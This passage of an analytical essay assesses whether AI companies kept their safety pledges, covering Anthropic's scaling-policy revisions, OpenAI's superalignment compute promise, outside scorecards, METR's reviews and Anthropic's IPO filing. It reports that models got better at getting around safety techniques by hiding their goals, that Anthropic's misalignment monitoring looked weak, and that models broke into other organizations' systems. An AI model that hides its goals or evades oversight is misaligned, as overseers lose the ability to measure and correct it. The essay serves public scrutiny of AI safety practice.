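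Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, because a pause would have been a credible warning that could push governments to act. A report admitting unacceptable risk while defending a release would not have the same effect. They became more positive partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. That makes the loss smaller, but Anthropic had let people believe for more than two years that the promise was binding.

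The most important threshold in version 3 is AI that doubles the rate of AI progress or can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers. On July 8, within nine months of version 3's release, Anthropic revised this definition to make clear that steady progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of July 15. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that those models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

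On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) noted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, says the model hasn't met it. Both can be true, because the system card covers a single model and the statement to investors covers the direction of Anthropic's research.

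Under the 2025 version, a similar finding would have required Anthropic to provide security against government hackers, or pause if it couldn't. Under version 3, Anthropic could continue because OpenAI was too close behind for the conditional pause to apply. By the time of the test, Anthropic had already changed its promise to pause, and the change made a practical difference. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, still lists the July version as current.

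### The roadmap

The roadmap is meant to make up for some of what Anthropic dropped. Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals ambitious but achievable, and records what happens to each. Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the original wording and deadlines, so outsiders can follow the changes without searching for old versions of the page.

Anthropic met one goal early. It had until January 2027 to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological safeguards as effectively as the people in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for finding them. By October 2026, the system had beaten the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. Each attempt took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the bounty program. Anthropic ran the comparisons itself, but the results are unusually specific.

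On March 29, three days before the deadline, it also finished a report on how long to keep customers' data. It had promised to then either set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't, so it kept the promise when it announced on May 5 that it wouldn't set one.

A plan for testing extreme security took longer. On May 5, ten days before an interim deadline, Anthropic postponed it to September 30 to concentrate on more ordinary security improvements. By the new date it had built prototypes and listed the controls it would need, but hadn't focused on physical security, which the original description included. Anthropic says it "broadly achieved" the substantive parts of the goal. The postponement was probably sensible, since most attackers use ordinary weaknesses.

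The results for alignment were worse. Anthropic set an October 1 deadline for systematically checking its training data against Claude's constitution and thoroughly testing its own arguments that the models were safe. It stopped the routine data checks because they found nothing that other reviews had missed, and admitted that it had tested its arguments less extensively than intended. It retired the goal on October 19.

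Dropping a useless check is reasonable, but the weak testing of safety arguments was a shortfall, and it came at a bad time. Anthropic had written that it expected to meet most of its roadmap goals by the time AI could dramatically speed up research, which it thought might happen as soon as early 2027. In November it announced that it had met that threshold. By then it had retired its only alignment goal, and two other goals weren't due until January.

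Two of Anthropic's policy goals will soon be easy to check because they have deadlines. The company promised to publish a proposal on outside evaluators by December 15, 2026. It also promised to publish, by January 15, 2027, either a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to research how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

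The pledge was less generous than it sounded. The words "to date" fixed the amount at its July 2023 level, so its share of OpenAI's computing power would shrink as the company grew. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had risen from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity would be 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 capacity. OpenAI also didn't specify whether the team would get the full amount each year or spread over four years.

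The team apparently never got the promised 20% of compute, however the pledge is interpreted. In May 2024 Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the team's share had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike made a similar complaint publicly when he resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it.

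The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time. But after US senators asked about the promise in the summer of 2024, Altman described it differently, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

That could be far more computing power, because it isn't tied to the 2023 level. But it could also include the filters that stop ChatGPT from giving offensive answers, and OpenAI needs those filters to sell its product. The original promise was for research on a problem no current customer has, and such research is the easiest kind to cut when chips are scarce.

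The best available evidence suggests that OpenAI broke the original promise within a year. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept the broader version without knowing how much computing power it gives to safety work and what it counts as safety.

OpenAI has continued alignment research but has reorganized it several times. John Schulman, a co-founder who took over much of the work, left for Anthropic in August 2024, as Leike had. OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Reorganizing teams doesn't necessarily reduce research. OpenAI also moved resources toward safety when it slowed Astra in August 2026, but nobody outside the company can compare that shift with the 20% it promised in 2023.

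### The Preparedness Framework and riskier rivals

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The company promised to deploy only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after adding safeguards, and to continue developing only those rated "high" or lower.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework's four risk levels with two, High and Critical. It also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people's beliefs, under the framework, and said it would handle that risk mainly through rules for models and users. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company no longer promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models, which are given extra training for a particular purpose, unless it planned to release their weights. OpenAI's list of changes did not mention this.

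The most controversial addition was about competitors. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge any adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

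These conditions are better than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, particularly because OpenAI would have to acknowledge publicly when it used the clause. But similar clauses at several companies could still lower standards throughout the industry without any company breaking its own rules. If one company weakens its safeguards, a second can weaken its own while staying slightly safer than the first, and a third can then cite both to justify doing the same.

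OpenAI has so far behaved better than the clause might suggest. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer, as High risk for biology and added safeguards before release, although it had no definite evidence that the model had reached that level.

Astra was a harder test of OpenAI's framework, whose 2025 version required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The August slowdown came before OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. That probably counts as keeping the promise, but only people inside OpenAI know whether development stopped when the framework required it.

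### Google, xAI and Meta

Google promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, but didn't publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until April 16. Google argued that the release was experimental and that documentation would come when the model was generally available. But people were already using the model, and the experimental label didn't limit any dangerous abilities it had.

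Google kept this promise about three weeks late. Sixty British lawmakers accused it in August of violating commitments it had made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google did better that November, when it released Gemini 3 Pro with a model card and a separate report on its safety framework.

xAI also made promises in Seoul, where companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before another summit in Paris in February 2025. xAI published only a draft in time, and it applied to future models that weren't yet in development. It said it would finish the framework within three months, but took six. In the meantime it released Grok 4, then its best model, without a system card, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it publicly. The card and the finished framework both came in August 2025, about six weeks after the model. xAI therefore kept its promise late, and missed the release when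 the framework would have been most useful.

Meta published its framework on time, a week before the Paris summit. In it, Meta promised not to release models it judged to be high risk and to stop developing those it judged to be critical risk. Outsiders could check that Meta published the framework, but they mostly can't check whether it keeps these promises, because Meta judges the risk of its own models. In April 2026 Meta replaced the framework with a new one when it released Muse Spark, a model whose weights it kept private. The private weights made the promises somewhat easier to keep, since Meta can still withdraw the model.

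Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on new frontier models when they release them. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for these companies, but a finding that they broke the law would be embarrassing. The law also gives them a reason to promise less, because they mostly choose what their frameworks contain.

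### The Calvin and Amodei ledger

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, made a similar complaint about Anthropic's compliance framework in October 2026. It was one of nine reasons he gave for doubting the company. Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at Anthropic's expense. Amodei's reply, posted early on October 21, was viewed more than 800,000 times, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

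The table lists Calvin's items and summarizes Amodei's answers, as Mowshowitz reported them.

| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. A team designing Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business that predates his call to slow down |
| 2. Deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| 3. Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | The same |
| 4. Huge internal spending on computing power to speed up AI research | The same |
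| 5. Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Defended as necessary flexibility |
| 6. A weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models | Defended as necessary flexibility |
| 7. The letter to Congress blaming a misconfigured test | Could have handled it better |
| 8. The comment "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House accord | Could have handled it better |
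| 9. The draft bill | Could have handled it better |

Amodei made concessions about a letter, a comment and a draft, all of which Anthropic could correct without changing how it builds its models. He defended everything that affects how fast Anthropic develops AI or what it must do before continuing.

His answer to the first four items is also incomplete. Having started them before September would be a good excuse if Anthropic had stopped afterward. The chip team matters less, because a company could design chips and still develop AI carefully. But items 3 and 4 are about AI helping to build AI, which Amodei had given as a main reason for slowing down.

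Amodei thinks his own list far outweighs Calvin's. The next table sorts the acts on his list by cost, by whether Anthropic was forced to take them, and by whether they also helped its business. These judgments are approximate and are not Amodei's.

| Amodei's item | Cost to Anthropic | Forced? | Also good for business? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back Mythos-class models from February to June | High: months of sales and part of its lead | Partly, by the danger of cyberattacks | Somewhat: the delay advertised their power |
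| Dispute with the Defense Department | High: government business and a legal fight | No | Yes, through publicity |
| Giving 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund | High, but shareholders bear it | No | Somewhat: good publicity before a share sale |
| Strict biological safeguards | Medium: lost and annoyed customers | Partly, by its own policy | Somewhat: they reassure cautious buyers |
| Not selling to Chinese-controlled companies | Medium: lost sales | No | Somewhat: it makes Claude harder for competitors to copy |
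| Supporting SB 53 | Low to medium: political hostility | No | Slightly: Anthropic already did much of what the law requires |
| Detailed reports and system cards | Low to medium: staff time and bad headlines | Partly, by law | Somewhat: they support its reputation |
| Supporting export controls on chips | Low: friction with Nvidia | No | Yes: they hold back Chinese competitors |
| "Policy on the AI Exponential" | Low: accusations of self-interest | No | Possibly, if the rules burden competitors more |

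Anthropic's delay of Mythos is good evidence that it will give up money for safety. The company had the models in February, but until June it let only a small group of cyber defense partners use them while it built stronger safeguards. Amodei wrote that this probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But releasing a model that can break into computer systems also risks lawsuits and government action, so even a careless company might have waited for a while.

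An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times in 2025 that refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The dispute with the Defense Department was riskier, because Anthropic couldn't know how the public would react. It could have avoided the dispute by agreeing to the government's terms. Many people took Anthropic's side, and the company benefited commercially when Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps.

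The June essay is weaker evidence because a company gives up little by proposing rules that Congress is unlikely to pass, whatever its motive. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the essay's proposals as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance.

Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for every act. Mowshowitz didn't think any of the acts were schemes, but he thought other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. If he's right, the acts may still have made AI safer, but they are weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do when it had a real choice.

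Calvin's list is largely about how fast Anthropic is moving and what might stop it, while Amodei's is largely about the precautions it takes along the way. The two lists don't simply cancel out, because a company can take excellent precautions while rushing to build something it can't control.

Amodei's reply depends on his "race to the top" strategy, in which Anthropic stays at the frontier so that competitors will copy its safety practices. On that view, the chips and computing deals are part of how Anthropic makes AI safer. Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that had adopted similar safety frameworks, which supports the strategy. But they also worried that competitors would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks, so Anthropic's influence could also lower safety standards.

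### Revision and retreat

The best argument for changing a pledge is that keeping a bad one can do harm. In 2023 nobody knew how to test for many of the dangers these policies covered, and companies were writing rules for models that didn't exist yet. Anthropic's three-month testing schedule could have led to rushed tests, and its fixed lists of safeguards could have become outdated. A pause could also have left a careless competitor in the lead.

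Williams and Freund write that instead of dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic could have kept it and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and later used the exception. They think admitting the problem was better than either, and I see little value in a promise that a company privately expects to escape.

But this defense works better for some changes than for others. Learning that biology tests give ambiguous results is a good reason to rewrite a rule that depends on them. Competition is a weaker reason, because Anthropic knew about it when it made the promise. In its 2023 policy, it warned of a "race to the bottom" and gave that as its reason for not using competitors' models to excuse its own. It may still have underestimated the pressure.

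A company that is really learning should also make some rules stricter, and Anthropic did so in its later revisions. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews of risk reports, and in July it began requiring itself to disclose when it redacts them. The July revision also reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see the full reports, from all regular staff to at least 200. Some changes therefore increased openness and others reduced it, but the promise to stop only became weaker.

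A company could make its revisions more credible by limiting how quickly it can weaken its rules. Anthropic's board has to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. If weaker rules had taken effect only after six months, unless outside reviewers agreed to an earlier date, Anthropic could still have corrected its mistakes. But to release Opus 4, it would have had to meet the old security standard, persuade the reviewers, or wait.

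## Outside scorecards, independent reviews and securities filings

Tracking pledges one at a time requires choosing which ones to track, and a critic would choose differently from the company. Researchers and nonprofits have tried to avoid this problem by scoring many companies against the same list of questions. METR has reviewed internal company evidence that the public can't see. Since October 2026, investors have also had a securities filing, which they can sue over, in which Anthropic describes its own dangers.

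### Scoring what companies publish

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed rubric based on the eight promises of 2023. The average score was 52%. Scores ranged from 13% for Apple, which joined a year after the first seven companies, to 83% for OpenAI.

The companies did especially badly on their promise to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to run a model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50%.

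The promise to protect model weights has three main parts: give access only to staff who need it, watch for insider threats, and store the weights securely. As a simplified example of the scoring, suppose each part is worth one point. A company whose website describes its secure storage and its insider-threat program, but not who has access, gets two points out of three, or 67%. A company that does all three but publishes nothing about them gets zero.

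So the 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights. Weights are extremely valuable, and a company has good commercial reasons to guard them whether or not it made a commitment to the White House. It may also have good reason not to describe its protections in detail, because that could help a thief. But when a company discloses nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it guards its weights carefully. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

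The promises also covered different models at different companies. For the first seven companies, they applied to new models more advanced than the industry frontier, while for the eight that joined in September 2023, they applied to new models more advanced than the company's own best. The second standard covers more new models at a company far behind the leaders.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a project based at Stanford, has 100 indicators worth one point each, so its scores are easier to read as percentages. A company could gain a point, for example, by disclosing how much its test questions overlap with its training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

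Part of that fall probably comes from changes to the index. The researchers added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. xAI tied for last place with 14 points, and IBM came first with 95. IBM's models are far from the most capable, so the company has fewer secrets that competitors would want and fewer dangerous abilities to explain.

The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle. The researchers suggested that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to be highly transparent. They also found that companies tend to publish the results of their tests for abilities and risks but too little about their methods for anyone to reproduce the results, and that few companies involve outsiders in the testing.

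### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, isn't a neutral publisher, since it organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But a panel of independent experts does the grading. Besides public documents, the panel sees companies' answers to a survey, though these are still the companies' own accounts. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies had completed the survey for the first time.

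The table shows some of the grades from the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The index covers nine companies, but not Microsoft.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
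| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Grade in winter 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |

The three leading companies all scored highest on information sharing and lowest on existential safety. The panel gave none of the companies more than a D+ on existential safety, although their executives have been warning about extinction since 2023.

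The scores use US grade points, where an A+ is worth 4.3, a B 3.0 and an F 0. Anthropic's six grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. Its official score is slightly higher, at 2.66 (62% of the maximum), because letter grades round the underlying scores down.

OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but it missed another C+ by only 0.02 points. xAI's fall is more significant. Its D in winter required a score of at least 1.0, so it lost at least 0.35 points. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth.

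In February, between the two editions, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but its grade didn't change. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. But the index has 37 indicators, so even an important change to one promise can have little effect on the average.

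A company could also raise its average without making its models safer. Anthropic was 0.04 points short of a B-. If the six areas count equally, which fits the published scores, raising its information-sharing score by about a quarter of a grade point would close the gap. Anthropic could do that by publishing more about tests it already runs, even if its D+ for existential safety didn't change.

A company can also do more for safety than its grade shows. Suppose it tests whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, finds a problem, and delays the release for two months to fix it. If it tells nobody, perhaps because the details could help a terrorist, a panel working from public documents can't give it any credit. A company that ran a weaker test and published all of it could get a better grade.

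Publishing has some value of its own, since outsiders can find mistakes only in what they can read. But eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) correctly notes that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

### Reviews from inside Anthropic

METR can see some of what the scorecards miss. In 2026 it published three reviews of parts of Anthropic's risk reports. Each time, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but criticized how Anthropic had argued or presented the case.

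In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up AI research substantially before automating it fully.

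METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that came later, including its own tests of the model. Someone who heard only that an outside evaluator had agreed with Anthropic would get a much too favorable impression of Anthropic's report.

The October review was about misalignment. Anthropic's August report had raised the company's estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, giving "low" as their best guess.

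Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than that Anthropic had trained them well or would catch them misbehaving. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

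Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk is low partly because its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also claims that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that Anthropic would probably be able to limit any harm. A better model can undermine the claim about abilities within months. If the claims about alignment and safeguards are weak, little would then keep the risk low.

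The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could find errors in the argument but would have had trouble finding facts that Anthropic had missed. The same report disclosed that Anthropic took 11 months to notice a gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or black out parts of it, but did neither. METR made only small changes to wording and methods in response to the company's comments. This counts in Anthropic's favor, given how critical the review was. The right to veto is still a problem for readers, who would probably never find out about a review that a company had blocked.

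### A factor of two

METR had far better access for its November work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for just over 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

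The estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had about doubled is uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The benchmark scores alone gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of them gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, so without AI the rate might have been about 1.2 times the old one.

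Staff thought AI had a much bigger effect on their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that in informal polls, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the computers to run it.

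METR's most useful finding for judging Anthropic's public statements came from comparing the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

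METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a threshold, and "less than two" put the company below it.

The public sentence wasn't false, since 1.97 is less than the limit of two. But Anthropic told METR privately that it might already be over the limit, and gave the public a firmer answer than it had. Lyon and Maxwell described this kind of selective disclosure in their work on greenwashing.

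Readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) describes where a redaction affected METR's conclusions but can't show what was redacted. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

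His reason is plausible. If Anthropic has found something that doubles its rate of progress, publishing it would help competitors and speed up the race, which people worried about AI want to slow down. But the same reason would also be a convenient excuse for hiding something embarrassing. METR used its right to tell readers when important evidence was missing, so they can at least see how much they have to take on trust.

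### Can METR check Anthropic?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and isn't independent enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such close ties to a client would have to step aside.

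The point about authority is hard to dispute, because METR can't make Anthropic fix anything it finds. Half a person-year is also very little for a company of this size.

METR's published findings give less support to the charge of bias. METR wrote that Anthropic's report was far from adequate, that the company's monitoring looked weaker from the inside, and that its public wording left out important doubts. A friendly reviewer could easily have softened those findings. METR's estimate of a doubling is a poorer test of its independence, because it helped Dario Amodei, who had been warning since September that AI was speeding up AI research. But METR's staff hadn't expected a large acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so the evidence seems to have changed their minds.

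Academic scorecards have similar problems on a smaller scale. AI companies often want to hire the people who know enough to judge them. Kevin Klyman, who worked on the Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025, though the scores were already final and he had no further part in the project.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk about auditing AI companies for the risk of losing control of AI. Financial auditors apply settled rules to claims in a standard form, but AI companies don't make standard claims about risk, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

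If Cotra is right, even a perfectly independent evaluator with full access would have to rely heavily on judgment, and other experts would need to see the evidence to challenge that judgment. That makes the redactions more harmful than they would be in an ordinary audit. For now, readers who haven't seen the evidence have to decide how much to trust METR, much as customers have to decide how much to trust Anthropic.

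### What Anthropic tells investors

Unlike a risk report, Anthropic's S-1, which it published on October 26, is a registration statement under the Securities Act of 1933. The act lets people who buy shares sue if the statement misstates an important fact or leaves out one that the law required. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at about 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

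The length of a risk section doesn't show much. Meta went public in 2012 as a social network. The second-longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, was from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and isn't generally seen as a threat to humanity. Lawyers add risks because a company can get into trouble for leaving one out but rarely for including too many.

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company share this concern. Anthropic also wrote that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models. It added that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including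 by hiding their goals, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

In its commercial, Anthropic asked whether AI can be trusted. The statement about measurement is the closest thing to an answer that the company has published for a wide audience. It isn't reassuring, because if Anthropic gets worse at measuring whether its models are aligned, it will have less basis for telling anyone to trust them. Viewers wouldn't have learned this from the commercial or the campaign's website.

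Anthropic also warned in the filing that an AI catastrophe could cause more damage than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. After a disaster short of extinction, there might therefore be nobody able to pay the victims, even if a court held Anthropic responsible. Essays about extinction rarely discuss these consequences.

In other ways the filing is vaguer than the company's public warnings. Amodei wrote in a September essay that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. In the S-1, Anthropic wrote that increasingly autonomous systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale", but it gave no date, so investors can't check the warning as they could check Amodei's forecast. The filing does cover more kinds of danger than his essay.

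The sentence about autonomous systems uses the word "could", but Anthropic's models had already broken into other organizations' systems. US courts have sometimes found it misleading for a company to describe a risk as something that might happen when it already had. Anthropic had disclosed its incidents in July, but a reader who knew only that sentence would think nothing of the kind had happened yet.

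The filing gives some support to one item on Amodei's list of costly decisions, the dispute with the Defense Department. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the court case ended, and could lead customers to delay purchases or avoid its products. In September, an appeals court had upheld the government's designation of the company as a supply chain risk. The filing shows that the company considered the dispute a serious risk, but it doesn't prove that the dispute hurt the business overall, since a list of risks leaves out benefits such as publicity.

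On the whole, the S-1 matches Anthropic's essays well and its advertising less well. It's better evidence than an essay that the company takes these risks seriously as a legal matter, but not much better evidence that its leaders are sincerely worried. A company faces more legal risk for understating a danger than for overstating it. Even a company that privately dismissed the risk of extinction might include it if its chief executive kept talking about it in public. The founders also made the warnings part of their pitch to investors. In a letter, they presented Anthropic as "a deeply values-driven organization", founded largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

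### The threshold in November

The legal pressure may have mattered more in November. In its November 5 review, METR said only that it was plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the acceleration threshold. But Mowshowitz quoted Cotra as saying that she read METR's findings and Anthropic's policy to mean the threshold had already been crossed. Anthropic amended its S-1 five days after the review, and nine days before its shares began trading, to tell investors that it had met the threshold.

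The company said it wasn't relying on "what we have observed from current models", so it accepted the conclusion but didn't concede that its August report had been wrong.

Over about three months, Anthropic told the public that the speedup was less than two, told METR that it might be more, and told investors that the threshold was met. The facts had changed somewhat, because the August report covered models up to July 15 and the company had better ones by November. But the firmest admission appeared in the document with the most legal risk, after an outside evaluator had published. If Anthropic had said nothing and METR turned out to be right, investors could have complained about the omission, while Claude users who read the August report had no similar remedy.

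OpenAI has put off its share sale until at least 2027, so there is no public registration statement to compare with Altman's speeches. A filing would be useful because OpenAI's commercials hardly mention danger, while Altman told the UN Security Council that even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe was too high. The company's lawyers will have to decide which message to give investors. Once the filing is public, readers can check whether it reports the Hugging Face attack and the paused training runs as past events or mentions such events only as possible risks.

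### Executives' warnings as evidence in court

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The complaint cites cyberattacks and other harmful acts by AI systems, along with the companies' own warnings that AI could one day wipe out humanity. The plaintiffs argue that no other industry is allowed to treat making unsafe products as inevitable.

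The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and building AI that improves itself. When the suit was filed, no court had ruled on the claims and no company had responded.

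The plaintiffs face a difficult case. Under that law, private parties have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, and a nonprofit can't easily show such a loss from a catastrophe that hasn't happened. They also have to persuade a judge to use a general consumer law to stop work at several of the world's most valuable companies, which Congress has chosen not to do. An executive who says that AI might be catastrophic isn't admitting that it's illegal to build it.

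The plaintiffs are campaigning too. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) describes AI systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". The cyberattacks are real, but executives have mostly talked about bioweapons as a risk, which AI could help people make and company safeguards are meant to prevent.

Sacks and other critics have treated the warnings as a trick to get regulation, while the nonprofits take them literally and want a court to act on them. Even if the suit fails, it makes public warnings riskier for a company, because an opponent may quote them in court. A company that keeps issuing them despite that risk is showing slightly more conviction than before.

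The same consequence also gives companies a reason to warn less. The executives who spoke most openly about extinction provided the most material for the complaint, and a company that had only advertised a helpful assistant would have provided very little. Securities law gives companies a reason to warn more, but only if they sell shares to the public. Companies may therefore move frank statements about danger out of speeches and essays and into the risk sections of filings, which ordinary people almost never read.

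### Where the checks agree and clash

The table compares the findings on three questions about Anthropic, the only company that people have examined closely in all three ways.

| | AI Safety Index | METR | Anthropic's S-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Anthropic ready for AI that humans might lose control of? | D+ for existential safety | Risk low for now, but the case for that is "far from adequate" | Its ability to measure alignment may decline |
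| Is Anthropic open about what it knows? | B+ for information sharing, the highest grade in the index | Withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative | Describes more dangers than its advertising does |
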